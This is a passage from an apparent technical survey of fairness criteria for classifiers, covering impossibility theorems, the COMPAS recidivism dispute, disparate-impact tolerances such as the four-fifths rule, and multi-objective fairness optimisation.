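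The lottery discards the score's information about how those 2,000 people differ. An applicant near the top can lose a place to one near the middle, and two applicants with identical scores can get different answers. The lender could fill the same 1,500 places with 60 more repayers by following the ranking, but equal opportunity would then fail. It could avoid an explicit lottery by hiding some of group B's data from the model, or by deliberately skipping some high scorers. Any such method has to reduce the signal in group B to 0.167, from the 0.25 available from the score at this true positive rate.

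### When thresholds alone are enough

The lender has to discard information only because its score is too accurate for group B. If the score were less accurate there, and the threshold that selected half of B's repayers also selected a third of its defaulters, an ordinary threshold in each group would satisfy both criteria. One curve with this property is TPR = FPR^0.63. On that curve, a random repayer in group B outscores a random defaulter 61% of the time, compared with 67% in group A.

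Thresholds alone satisfy both criteria when, at the same true positive rate, the ratio of group A's signal to group B's is (1 − p(B)) / (1 − p(A)). In the example that ratio is 1.5, which matches the signals of 0.25 and 0.167. With these two curves, the match occurs only at a true positive rate of 0.5. At a lower rate, group B's score would again be too accurate, and the lender would need a lottery in that group. At a higher rate, it would need a lottery in group A instead.

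Whether the lender has a weak score for group B or weakens a good one, it approves 500 repayers and 1,000 defaulters from that group. Once the score is good enough for group B to reach the required point, the lender has no incentive to improve it further for that group, because satisfying both criteria would mean discarding the improvement. This remains true in the example when both rules can move, because group A's curve then limits accuracy.

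Hardt and colleagues show that under equalized odds, by contrast, the best achievable ROC curve is the lower of the two groups' curves at every false positive rate. A lender whose score is worse for group B can therefore improve its results only by predicting better for group B.

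## The impossibility theorems and which criteria they rule out

Two theorems from 2016 started the current debate over conflicting fairness criteria. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, and Chouldechova, whose paper first appeared that October, each proved that certain criteria cannot all hold when base rates differ. Both theorems concern a conflict between equal error rates and predictions that mean the same thing in each group. Neither involves demographic parity, which Chouldechova defines but sets aside, and which Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish from their own conditions. The theorems therefore do not show that disparate impact and equal opportunity conflict, and the bank's operating point C meets both criteria.

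Parity does appear in three related results. The table lists all five, with the exceptions that remain when base rates differ.

| Criteria that cannot all hold | Exceptions |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Decisions unrelated to the outcome |
| Demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity | Nobody selected is qualified |
| Equalized odds and predictive parity (Chouldechova) | Nobody selected is qualified, or everybody selected is |
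| Calibration, plus equal average scores among qualified people and among unqualified people (Kleinberg and colleagues) | Perfect prediction |
| Calibration and the same distribution of scores in both groups | None |

Matsui Smola and Smola note that test-fairness researchers in the 1960s and 1970s had already shown that their own definitions cannot all hold at once.

### Parity and equalized odds

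If both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, only the base-rate term of the selection gap is left:

SR(A) − SR(B) = (p(A) − p(B)) × (TPR − FPR)

Parity makes the left side zero, so one of the factors on the right must be zero. If the base rates differ, TPR must equal FPR, which means the classifier selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

At point C, the bank meets parity and equal opportunity, but its false positive rates are 10% in group A and 25.6% in group B. To make those equal as well, the bank would have to approve repayers and non-repayers at the same rate, such as 30% or 70%, so its decisions would be no better than a lottery at identifying who will repay.

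Matsui Smola and Smola prove the same result for scores. If a score has the same distribution in both groups overall, among their qualified members, and among their unqualified members, it is unrelated to the outcome. Their proof also covers training data. Methods like Feldman and colleagues' repair alter this data so that any model trained on it will meet parity. If the altered data also guaranteed equalized odds for every such model, it would contain nothing that helps predict the outcome.

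### Parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity

There are two ways to calculate what share of a group are true positives. One starts from the people the classifier selects and the other from the people who are qualified, so

SR × PPV = p × TPR

In group A at point C, both sides of the equation equal 0.233. Parity equalizes the selection rate across groups, predictive parity equalizes precision, and equal opportunity equalizes the true positive rate (TPR). If all three hold, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives (p(A) − p(B)) × TPR = 0, so either the base rates are equal or the classifier selects nobody who is qualified. Defrance and De Bie reach the same two solutions by working through the cells of the confusion matrices.

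The exception has no practical use. A bank could meet all three criteria by lending to 30% of each group and choosing only people who will default, since the true positive rate and the positive predictive value would then be zero in both groups. A lottery would not meet them, because its positive predictive value would equal each group's base rate, 33% in group A and 10% in group B.

Any two of the three criteria can hold together. The third rate then differs between the groups by the ratio of their base rates, which is 3.3 for the bank.

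| Criteria met | Shared rates | Rate that differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity and equal opportunity | SR 30%, TPR 70% | PPV | 77.8% | 23.3% |
| Parity and predictive parity | SR 10%, PPV 80% | TPR | 24% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity and predictive parity | TPR 70%, PPV 54% | SR | 43% | 13% |

In the last row, the disparate impact ratio is 0.30, the same as for a perfect predictor. A lender that meets equal opportunity and predictive parity exactly passes the four-fifths rule only if the lower base rate is at least four-fifths of the higher one.

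### The COMPAS dispute

Both theorems of 2016 were responses to an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica matched the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with their later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and some other minor violations. The scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated anything above 4 as high risk.

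The positive outcome here is reoffending, and "selected" means labeled high-risk. Black defendants had the higher recorded base rate, so they correspond to group A. The rates below follow from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Selection rate | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
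| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it labeled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, and among those who did reoffend, it was much more likely to label white defendants low-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, reanalyzed the data and rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, which is predictive parity. Other critics cited by Chouldechova found that the scores were calibrated. The two sides did not disagree much about the numbers, since ProPublica had published the positive predictive values alongside the error rates.

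Raising ProPublica's cutoff, which some critics thought was too low, does not remove the difference in error rates. Chouldechova found a large difference when only scores above 7 count as high-risk, and ProPublica reported that at this cutoff the false positive rate was three times as high for Black defendants.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica built its data set. The mistake raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It also affected the positive predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The theorems do not depend on the exact figures, because they apply whenever two groups have different base rates.

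Demographic parity played little part in the argument, although COMPAS is far from meeting it. The tool labeled 58.8% of Black defendants and 34.8% of white defendants high-risk, a gap of 24 points and a white-to-Black ratio of 0.59. Unequal base rates alone would have produced a gap of only 3.5 points. If COMPAS had had the same error rates for Black defendants as for white defendants, it would have labeled 38.3% of Black defendants high-risk.

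### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that a tool with COMPAS's predictive values could not have had equal error rates as well. The proof is an identity that holds in any group. True positives make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying the two gives false positives as a share of the group, and dividing by 1 − p turns this into the false positive rate:

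FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the number of people who reoffend for each person who does not. In ProPublica's data, it is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If the other two factors were the same in both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still be 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, so base rates explain much, but not all, of the difference ProPublica found. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which raises the ratio, while its slightly higher positive predictive value for Black defendants lowers it.

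A designer can choose which of the three rates will differ. In the next table, the white defendants' rates are unchanged, two of the Black defendants' rates match them, and the third follows from the identity.

| Rates made equal | Rate that must differ | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | FPR | 23.5% | 38.3% |
| FPR and FNR | PPV | 59.1% | 70.2% |
| PPV and FPR | FNR | 47.7% | 68.0% |

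The first option is closest to what COMPAS did. Under the second, equalized odds, a high-risk label would be a stronger sign of reoffending for a Black defendant than for a white one, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same label differently depending on the defendant's race. The third would give people who do not reoffend the same chance of being wrongly labeled high-risk in both groups, but it would miss two-thirds of Black reoffenders and just under half of white reoffenders.

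When base rates differ, the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value (PPV) can all be equal across groups under the identity only if the false positive rate is zero. An imperfect tool can meet this condition. If it flagged half of the reoffenders in each group and nobody else, it would have a false positive rate of 0%, a false negative rate of 50% and a PPV of 100% in both. All three rates can also be equal if the classifier never selects a true positive. The identity does not cover this case because it divides by PPV, but Matsui Smola and Smola rearrange it to avoid the division and find both exceptions.

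Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, adds a third kind of measure, the number of people a classifier selects divided by the number who are actually positive. COMPAS overpredicted reoffending for Black defendants (a ratio of 1.14) and underpredicted it for white defendants (0.88). Miconi proves that when base rates differ, a classifier that equalizes this ratio, the two error rates, or the two predictive values must leave at least one measure in each of the other sets unequal, unless it makes no mistakes of one kind or gives everyone the same label. Equalizing the ratio makes selection rates proportional to base rates, as a perfect predictor does, whereas demographic parity makes selection rates equal.

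### Calibration and equal average scores

Kleinberg and colleagues study scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. In their model, the designer knows how likely people with each set of recorded characteristics are to be positive, which is more than any real designer knows. The designer sorts people into bins, possibly at random, and gives each bin a score. Kleinberg and colleagues then ask for three things:

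- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who are actually positive have the same average score in both groups. This is the counterpart of equal opportunity for scores.
- People who are actually negative have the same average score in both groups.

A short proof, close to the one that Matsui Smola and Smola give, uses only averages. Let s1 be the average score of positive people and s0 the average score of negative people, each shared by the two groups. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in each group must equal its base rate. The average is also a weighted average of s1 and s0, which gives

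p = p × s1 + (1 − p) × s0

or, rearranged, p × (1 − s1 + s0) = s0. Subtracting group B's equation from group A's leaves

(p(A) − p(B)) × (1 − s1 + s0) = 0

If the base rates differ, s1 − s0 must equal 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so s1 is 1 and s0 is 0, and every person has the right score.

COMPAS's base rates illustrate the conflict. Suppose a calibrated tool gave both Black and white reoffenders an average score of 0.6. People who did not reoffend would then average 0.42 if they were Black and 0.26 if they were white.

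The theorem has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions, though a judge learns nothing about any individual from it. The result holds for any method of assigning scores, including human judgment. It does not require full calibration, because the proof uses only each group's average score. According to Matsui Smola and Smola, Stewart and colleagues weakened the condition further in 2024 and found that the conflict remains if the average score misses the base rate by the same amount in both groups.

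### Parity and calibration

A score satisfies parity if it has the same distribution, and therefore the same average, in both groups. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, so a score can satisfy both parity and calibration only if the base rates are equal. There is no exception for perfect or constant scores. If the base rates differ, a perfect score fails parity, and a constant score fails calibration in at least one group because it cannot equal both base rates.

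The theorem applies to the scores, however, so a lender can still meet parity in its decisions. The lender with 4,000 applicants in each group did this with a different cutoff for each group. Even a shared cutoff can produce parity by coincidence. Suppose half of group A has a score of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, while half of group B has 0.6 and the other half 0.1. If these scores are calibrated, the base rates are 50% and 35%, and a cutoff of 0.5 selects half of each group.

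For yes-or-no decisions, the counterpart of calibration is predictive parity together with an equal false omission rate, which is the share of rejected people who are qualified. A group's qualified people are either selected or rejected, so

p = SR × PPV + (1 − SR) × false omission rate

If parity also holds, every term on the right is the same in both groups, so the base rates are too. Predictive parity alone is a weaker condition and can hold alongside parity, as in the bank's case with a selection rate of 10% and a PPV of 80%.

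### How many criteria can hold at once

The two groups' confusion matrices have four free numbers in total. Parity and equal opportunity reduce these to two, the shared true positive rate t and the shared selection rate q. Each further criterion adds an equation that normally removes one more, so a third criterion should leave one.

The count holds for each of five common criteria added to parity and equal opportunity. When base rates differ, each criterion fixes the shared true positive rate, t, and leaves the shared selection rate, q, free within limits.

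| Third criterion | What it requires of t | What the classifier must do |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | t = q | Select people without regard to the outcome |
| Predictive parity | t = 0 | Select nobody who is qualified |
| Equal false omission rates | t = 1 | Select everyone who is qualified |
| Treatment equality (the same ratio of false negatives to false positives) | t = 1 | Select everyone who is qualified |
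| Equal accuracy | t = 0.5 | Select exactly half of the qualified people |

The first two requirements rule out useful predictions. The next two can be met in principle, but a lender with an imperfect score may have to approve nearly everyone to be sure of approving every repayer. Equal accuracy is easier to meet. If the bank approved 30% of the applicants in each group, including half of the repayers, it would approve 1,000 repayers and 800 defaulters in group A, and 100 repayers and 500 defaulters in group B. Its predictions would be correct for 70% of the applicants in both groups and still better than chance.

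Defrance and De Bie checked every combination of seven criteria: parity, equal opportunity and the five in the table. By their definition, every pair is possible, but only five of the 35 triples are possible and no set of four is. A triple that fixes t at 0, 0.5 or 1 does not count as possible, because it also fixes the number of true positives, and the definition requires that every cell can vary.

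The five feasible triples are easier to understand with the reason each one works.

| Feasible triple | Why it is possible when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Parity, equal opportunity, equal false positive rates | A lottery meets all three |
| Equal opportunity, equal false positive rates, equal accuracy | The classifier is right equally often about qualified and unqualified people |
| Predictive parity, equal false omission rates, equal accuracy | Selections and rejections are equally likely to be correct |
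| Equal opportunity, predictive parity, treatment equality | The first two criteria imply the third |
| Equal false positive rates, equal false omission rates, treatment equality | The first two criteria imply the third |

Defrance and De Bie call a set of criteria maximal if adding any other criterion from the list would make the set impossible to satisfy. The 12 maximal sets are the five triples and seven pairs that do not belong to any feasible triple. Parity is in only one of the triples, the one a lottery satisfies. Defrance and De Bie confirm that any classifier meeting all three criteria in that triple makes predictions independent of the outcome.

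Other authors agree on the mathematics but call the same triple impossible because they use a stricter definition of "possible". The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, requires a classifier's predictions to have some relation to the outcome, which excludes lotteries. Defrance and De Bie left this requirement out because they wanted to know only whether some set of confusion matrices satisfies the criteria.

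The stricter meaning is more useful for someone choosing criteria. Under Defrance and De Bie's definition, equal false positive rates can be added to parity and equal opportunity, even though the decisions would then be worthless. The definition doesn't allow adding equal accuracy, which the bank could achieve while still favoring people who will repay. A practitioner who reads only the list of feasible triples would therefore misjudge which criteria can be added to these two.

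### More than two outcomes

Many decisions have more than two possible outcomes. A borrower, for example, might repay on time, repay late or default. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorems to these cases and to any number of groups, and shows that parity and equalized odds no longer always conflict.

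Suppose 50% of group A repay on time, 20% repay late and 30% default, while in group B the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. A lender approves 80% of the people who repay, whether on time or late, and 20% of those who default. Its approval rates for each outcome are the same in both groups, so equalized odds holds. Both groups have an overall approval rate of 62%, so parity holds too, and the decisions are still informative about default. The lender can satisfy both criteria because the groups differ only in how many people repay late instead of on time, and its decisions ignore that distinction.

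The general condition is that the differences in base rates must cancel out when the classifier turns true outcomes into predictions. Grazioso and colleagues write the classifier as a matrix that gives the probability of each prediction for each true outcome. For every group, multiplying this matrix by the differences between the group's base rates and the whole population's must give zero. With two outcomes, only a classifier whose predictions are unrelated to the outcome satisfies the condition. With three or more, an informative classifier can satisfy it, but Grazioso and colleagues expect this to be extremely rare in real data unless someone designs the classifier for it. Base rates come from the population and the matrix comes from training, so there is no reason to expect them to meet the condition otherwise.

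They also strengthen the result that equalized odds conflicts with predictions that mean the same thing in every group. An earlier proof assumed that every combination of group, prediction and outcome sometimes occurs. Grazioso and colleagues need only one prediction that the classifier sometimes makes for people with each true outcome, in a group whose base rates differ from the population's. If both criteria held, the group's share of each outcome would equal the population's share multiplied by the same factor. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so that factor must be 1, which contradicts the assumption that the base rates differ.

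### Why no finite checklist certifies fairness

The results so far concern criteria that cannot hold together. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a different kind of result, which applies even when the base rates are equal. They treat a criterion as a comparison of the two groups' averages. Parity, for example, compares the averages of a quantity that is 1 for people the classifier selects and 0 for everyone else. They show that if the two groups' data have different distributions, then for any finite list of such criteria that the groups satisfy, there is another that they violate.

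A simple case is a list with one item, equal average income. Everyone in group A earns $50,000, while half of group B earns $30,000 and half earns $70,000. The averages match, but a lender that requires an income of $60,000 would approve nobody in group A and half of group B. Adding equal approval rates at that lender to the list would rule out this pair of groups, but other pairs could meet both requirements and still differ.

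A counting argument proves that such groups always exist. Suppose the list has m criteria, and we change how many members of one group fall in each of m + 2 separate ranges of values in the data. Keeping the group's total size and the m averages fixed gives m + 1 equations in m + 2 unknowns. A system like this always has a solution other than changing nothing, so the group can change without affecting any criterion on the list.

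This argument requires data that can take infinitely many values. If the data can take only d values, d − 1 well-chosen criteria can establish that the groups' distributions are identical. A yes-or-no decision has two values, so parity alone establishes that its distribution is the same in both groups. The theorem therefore places no new restriction on parity and equal opportunity, and it would not help a lender decide between them. It does limit what an audit can conclude from the criteria it has checked. The theorem also uses a strict definition of fairness, under which the groups' data must be distributed identically. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a remaining difference matters for a decision depends on the application.

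Their experiments suggest that a well-chosen list of criteria can still cover most of the difference between two groups. The researchers measured the squared distance between the groups' distributions in three data sets and counted how many of the best criteria were needed to account for 90% of it. They needed 2 for the COMPAS data, 12 for US income data comparing men and women, and 30 for California income data comparing white and non-white respondents. Even after they matched the groups so that every recorded feature had exactly the same average in both, a statistical test could still tell the groups apart in all three data sets.

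## The four-fifths ratio and other tolerances

The theorems about incompatible criteria mostly require rates to be exactly equal, but many auditors accept a small difference. The four-fifths rule is the best-known such tolerance. It lets a classifier keep some of the accuracy it would lose under exact parity. How much it keeps depends on the base rates and on how many people the classifier selects.

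### The ratio under equalized odds

If a classifier has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both groups, its disparate impact ratio is

ratio = (p(B) × TPR + (1 − p(B)) × FPR) / (p(A) × TPR + (1 − p(A)) × FPR)

Let L be TPR divided by FPR, which is how many times likelier the classifier is to select a qualified person than an unqualified one. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by FPR gives

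ratio = (1 + p(B) × (L − 1)) / (1 + p(A) × (L − 1))

A lottery has an L of 1 and a ratio of 1. As false positives vanish, L grows without limit and the ratio falls toward p(B)/p(A). A perfect classifier therefore passes the four-fifths rule only if the lower base rate is at least four-fifths of the higher one. When the base rates are further apart than that, a classifier passes only if

L ≤ 1 + 0.2 / (0.8 × p(A) − p(B))

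For the lender with 4,000 applicants in each group and base rates of 0.5 and 0.25, the limit on L is 2.33. Its equal opportunity rule selects 50% of repayers and 25% of defaulters in both groups, so L is 2 and the four-fifths ratio is 0.833, which passes. For the bank, the limit is 2.2, so operating point B narrowly fails with an L of 2.33.

The lender can change this result just by moving its threshold. The next table uses the same score, with the same error rates in both groups.

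| TPR | FPR | Selected from A | Selected from B | Selection gap | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 220 | 130 | 2.25 points | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 9% | 780 | 570 | 5.25 points | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 25% | 1,500 | 1,250 | 6.25 points | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 70% | 49% | 2,380 | 2,170 | 5.25 points | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 81% | 3,420 | 3,330 | 2.25 points | 0.97 | 0.87 |

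The lender passes if it approves at least 43% of repayers. The most accurate equal opportunity rule, when both groups' thresholds can move, approves only 30% of them, so it fails. To pass, the lender could make more loans, including many more bad ones.

The size of the base rates matters as well as their ratio. With an L of 2, the disparate impact ratio is 0.83 for base rates of 50% and 25%, but 0.95 for base rates of 10% and 5%. When few people are qualified, most of those selected are false positives, and false positives make up a similar share of each group.

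### How much accuracy the tolerance saves

When the lender could adjust both groups' rules, equal opportunity alone allowed an accuracy of 68.1%, and adding exact parity lowered it to 65.6%. If the lender needed a ratio of only 0.8, it could reach 67.5%, so the second criterion lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points instead of 2.5.

That solution approves a third of the repayers in each group, with 889 approvals in group A and 711 in group B. It still needs a little randomness in group B, because thresholds alone would give a ratio below 0.8 at that true positive rate. Without randomness, a lender could instead approve 43% of repayers and get 67.1% of its decisions right.

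The tolerance also reduces the accuracy loss for a lender that can predict repayment perfectly, but doesn't remove it. Under the four-fifths rule, the lender has to approve 600 defaulters from group B instead of 1,000, which raises its accuracy from 87.5% to 92.5%.

### Ratios and differences

The selection gap is 2.25 points in both the first and last rows of the table of thresholds, but the ratio is 0.59 in one and 0.97 in the other. The four-fifths rule allows a gap of up to a fifth of the higher selection rate, which is 1 point for an employer that hires 5% of group A and 18 points for one that hires 90%. A fixed limit on the difference, by contrast, is too lenient when selection rates are low. With a limit of 5 points, the employer that hires 5% of group A could hire nobody from group B.

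The ratio is also unstable when selection rates are low. Suppose an employer considers 500 people from each group, each with a 2% chance of being hired. The employer will hire about 10 people from each group, and the ratio will fall below 0.8 about 60% of the time by chance alone. If everyone had a 50% chance, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time.

Counting rejections instead of selections also changes the ratio, as it did for the bank. If the lender divides rejection rates, it passes at every threshold in the table, including the one where its selection ratio is 0.59. Exact parity avoids this problem because equal selection rates imply equal rejection rates. Defrance and De Bie use this symmetry to show that swapping the positive and negative labels turns any possible combination of their criteria into another possible combination.

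*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the ratio as a general convention in fairness research, but reports the difference in selection rates for every domain it studies and adds the ratio where available. Reporting both is sensible because a disparity can look small by one measure and large by the other.

### Adding further criteria to the ratio

Defrance and De Bie also study the p% rule, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least p% of every other group's. The four-fifths rule sets p at 80, and exact parity sets it at 100. Any one of their other six criteria can hold alongside the p% rule whatever the value of p, because it can hold alongside exact parity, the strictest case.

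Meeting a required ratio is harder when the classifier must also satisfy two other criteria. Some pairs of criteria cap the ratio, while others allow any ratio below 1 but restrict the classifier more as the ratio rises. The table gives the results for pairs that include equal opportunity, using the lender's base rates of 0.5 and 0.25 as an example.

| Added to equal opportunity | Ratios allowed when base rates differ | What a ratio of 0.8 requires of the lender |
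|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | Any, but a ratio of 1 requires a lottery | An L of at most 2.33 |
| Predictive parity | At most p(B)/p(A) | Impossible, because the ratio is 0.5 |
| Equal false omission rates | Any, but a ratio of 1 requires approving every repayer | Approve every repayer, or at least 67% of group A and 83% of group B |
| Equal accuracy | Any, but a ratio of 1 requires a TPR of 50% | A TPR of at most 70%, if it approves half of group A |

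The tolerance helps most in the last row, where the lender could approve 70% of its repayers instead of the 50% that exact parity requires. It makes a difference in the second row only if the base rates are already close.

No three of the other criteria can hold at every level of the p% rule, because no three are compatible with exact parity.

### How much signal a tolerance allows

Kleinberg and colleagues extended their theorem to approximate fairness. If a score comes close to meeting their three conditions, either the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result covers what happens as the tolerance shrinks toward zero, so it doesn't show how much a tolerance of, say, five points would help.

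Matsui Smola and Smola give a version that is easier to apply. For a calibrated score, it adds how far qualified people's average score falls short of 1 to the average score of unqualified people. This sum is zero for a perfect score. The sum times the difference in base rates cannot exceed the larger of two gaps in average scores between the groups, one among qualified people and one among unqualified people.

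If the lender's score is calibrated, repayers average 0.55 in group A and 0.32 in group B, while defaulters average 0.45 and 0.23. The gap between the groups is about 0.23 for both repayers and defaulters. Each gap equals the difference in repayment rates, 0.25, times the sum of the repayers' shortfall from 1 and the defaulters' average, which is 0.90 in each group. To reduce both gaps to 0.05, the lender would need a far better predictor, with a sum of at most 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. In group A, for example, repayers could average 0.9 and defaulters 0.1.

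Their bound for parity and equalized odds follows from the three terms of the selection gap. Let ε be the selection gap, and let ρ be the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, ignoring signs. The true positive and false positive terms have weights that add up to 1, so together they cannot exceed ρ. The base-rate term is whatever remains of the selection gap, so it cannot exceed ε + ρ. Dividing by the difference in base rates gives a limit on the signal in each group:

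|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p(A) − p(B)|

The lender's equal opportunity rule meets this limit exactly. Its signal is 0.25 and the base rates differ by 0.25, so ε + ρ must be at least 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Its error rates are equal, and its selection gap is 0.0625.

The rule that met parity and equal opportunity has no selection gap, but its false positive rates differ by 0.083. The limit on its signal is therefore 0.33, and its actual signals are 0.25 in group A and 0.167 in group B. With tolerances ε and ρ both at 0.05, the lender's signal could be at most 0.4. If the base rates differed by 0.1 or less, the same tolerances would not limit the signal.

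Matsui Smola and Smola use a linear program to find the best decisions a given score allows. It chooses random thresholds for each group to maximize the signal while keeping ε + ρ within a set limit. They tested it on three data sets, splitting each at random ten times into fitting and testing data.

| Data set | Groups | Difference in base rates | Most signal with equalized odds | Resulting selection gap |
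|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US income) | Men and women | 0.199 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 0.132 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| ACS (California income) | White and non-white respondents | 0.086 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

In all 30 splits, the most signal possible with exact equalized odds equaled the most that any threshold could achieve in the harder-to-predict group. Equalized odds therefore did not lower the maximum signal for that group. Any further signal came only from the other group and required unequal error rates.

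A decision maker can shrink the selection gap by giving a random share of people the same answer regardless of their score, but this shrinks the signal by the same proportion. On the Adult dataset, halving the gap this way to about 0.06 would also halve the signal to about 0.32.

The bound follows from algebra, so no data could violate it, but the experiments show how close practical methods come to it. Three methods that try to remove group information from the data mostly fell well short of the limit. Exponentiated gradient, a standard training method, did better. With tight tolerances and the same goal as the linear program, it needed 0.95 to 1.08 times as much unfairness for the same signal on Adult, and 1.04 to 1.89 times as much on ACS. The COMPAS test set was too small to show whether the linear program's own rule stayed at the limit there.

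### How many models a small tolerance leaves

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) doubt that the impossibility theorems matter much in practice. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, they argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality, and that allowing small differences between groups leaves many models to choose from. They combine equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates (equal opportunity) and either predictive parity or equal accuracy, but not demographic parity.

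For the version with accuracy, they have a formula for the share of all pairs of false positive and false negative rates that are feasible. If each measure may differ by γ between the groups and the base rates differ by g, the share is

4γ/g − 4γ²/g²

With a tolerance of 0.05, this is 75% when the base rates differ by 0.2, and 100% when they differ by 0.1. But the formula counts every pair of error rates equally, and half of the feasible pairs belong to classifiers that do worse than chance.

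Predictive parity has no such formula, so Bell and colleagues rounded all rates to whole percentages and used a computer to count the combinations that work. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both were near 50%.

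In the COMPAS data, 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.4% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose a tool flagged 50% of Black reoffenders and 55% of white reoffenders, along with 28.5% of Black defendants and 23.8% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Its positive predictive values would be 65% and 60%, so none of these measures would differ by more than 5 points between the groups. The disparate impact ratio would be 0.91, although Bell and colleagues' criteria do not require that.

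The researchers then looked for solutions in five real data sets, on subjects such as school exams, loans and diabetes. For each of 32 combinations of data set, outcome and sensitive attribute, they searched for a list of people that met all three criteria within a small margin and in which at least 30% were false positives. Only three combinations had no solution at any list length. One was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. A task about travel times in the US had a larger difference in base rates, 21 percentage points between racial groups, but the rates were closer to 50%, and lists containing 5% to 55% of people met the criteria.

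These results show that suitable lists exist, but not that anyone could find them in practice, because the search used the true outcomes, which a real lender or school does not know in advance. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such models is an open problem.

They also found that shorter lists make the criteria easier to meet, which they attribute to higher precision. Another reason is that a fixed limit on the difference between groups is a weak test at low selection rates. Suppose the lender approved 40 people from each group, of whom 28 would repay. It would approve 1.4% of the repayers in group A and 2.8% of those in group B. The difference is only 1.4 percentage points, but repayers in group B would be twice as likely to be approved.

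*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real data sets that also found many models that were approximately fair by measures that are incompatible in theory. It concludes that the trade-offs in practice are often smaller than the theorems imply.

*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) combines demographic parity with equalized odds and predictive parity. Its method sorts scores into bins and moves some people in each group to other bins, changing the scores as little as possible. Each bin must contain a similar share of every group's members, of its qualified members and of its unqualified members. Within each bin, the fraction of people who are qualified must also be similar across groups.

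In a test on US census data about travel times, the method barely changed how well the scores ranked people. The chance that a randomly chosen positive case scored higher than a randomly chosen negative one fell from 74.39% to 74.37%. The largest parity gap in any bin fell from 3.1 to 2.1 points, and the largest equalized odds gap fell from 4.0 to 2.7. The largest predictive parity gap fell only from 17.4 to 14.8 points, so people with similar scores still had quite different rates of positive outcomes depending on their group.

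Hsu and colleagues do not dispute the impossibility theorems. Their tolerance applies to each bin separately, and in one set of experiments they used 50 bins and a tolerance of 3 points, which is more than the 2% of people in the average bin. Small gaps can also add up across bins. If each of the top 25 bins contained 2.5% of group A and 1.5% of group B, the gap in each bin would be only 1 point. But a lender that approved everyone in those bins would select 62.5% of group A and 37.5% of group B, a disparate impact ratio of 0.6.

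## Optimising for both: the reported finding of no conflict

A researcher can treat accuracy and each fairness criterion as separate objectives and look for the best compromises, instead of setting tolerances in advance. Liu and Vicente did this with parity and equal opportunity and concluded that the two do not conflict. They saw a real pattern in their data, but it doesn't support such a general conclusion.

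In multi-objective optimization, one model dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates.

### The three objectives

Liu and Vicente trained linear classifiers, which add up a person's features with different weights and select everyone whose total score is at least zero. They wanted to make three quantities small:

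- **Logistic loss** penalizes wrong predictions, and penalizes them more when the score is far on the wrong side of zero.
- **The parity proxy** is the squared covariance between group membership and the score. It is zero when the two groups have the same average score.
- **The false negative proxy** is the squared covariance between group membership and a person's shortfall, which is how far a qualified person's score falls below zero. The shortfall is zero for everyone else.

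The proxies are needed because the training method requires quantities that change smoothly, while selection rates and error rates jump when a person crosses the threshold. The covariance measure of errors comes from *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016). Unlike the parity proxy, the false negative proxy is not convex, so a search can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall.

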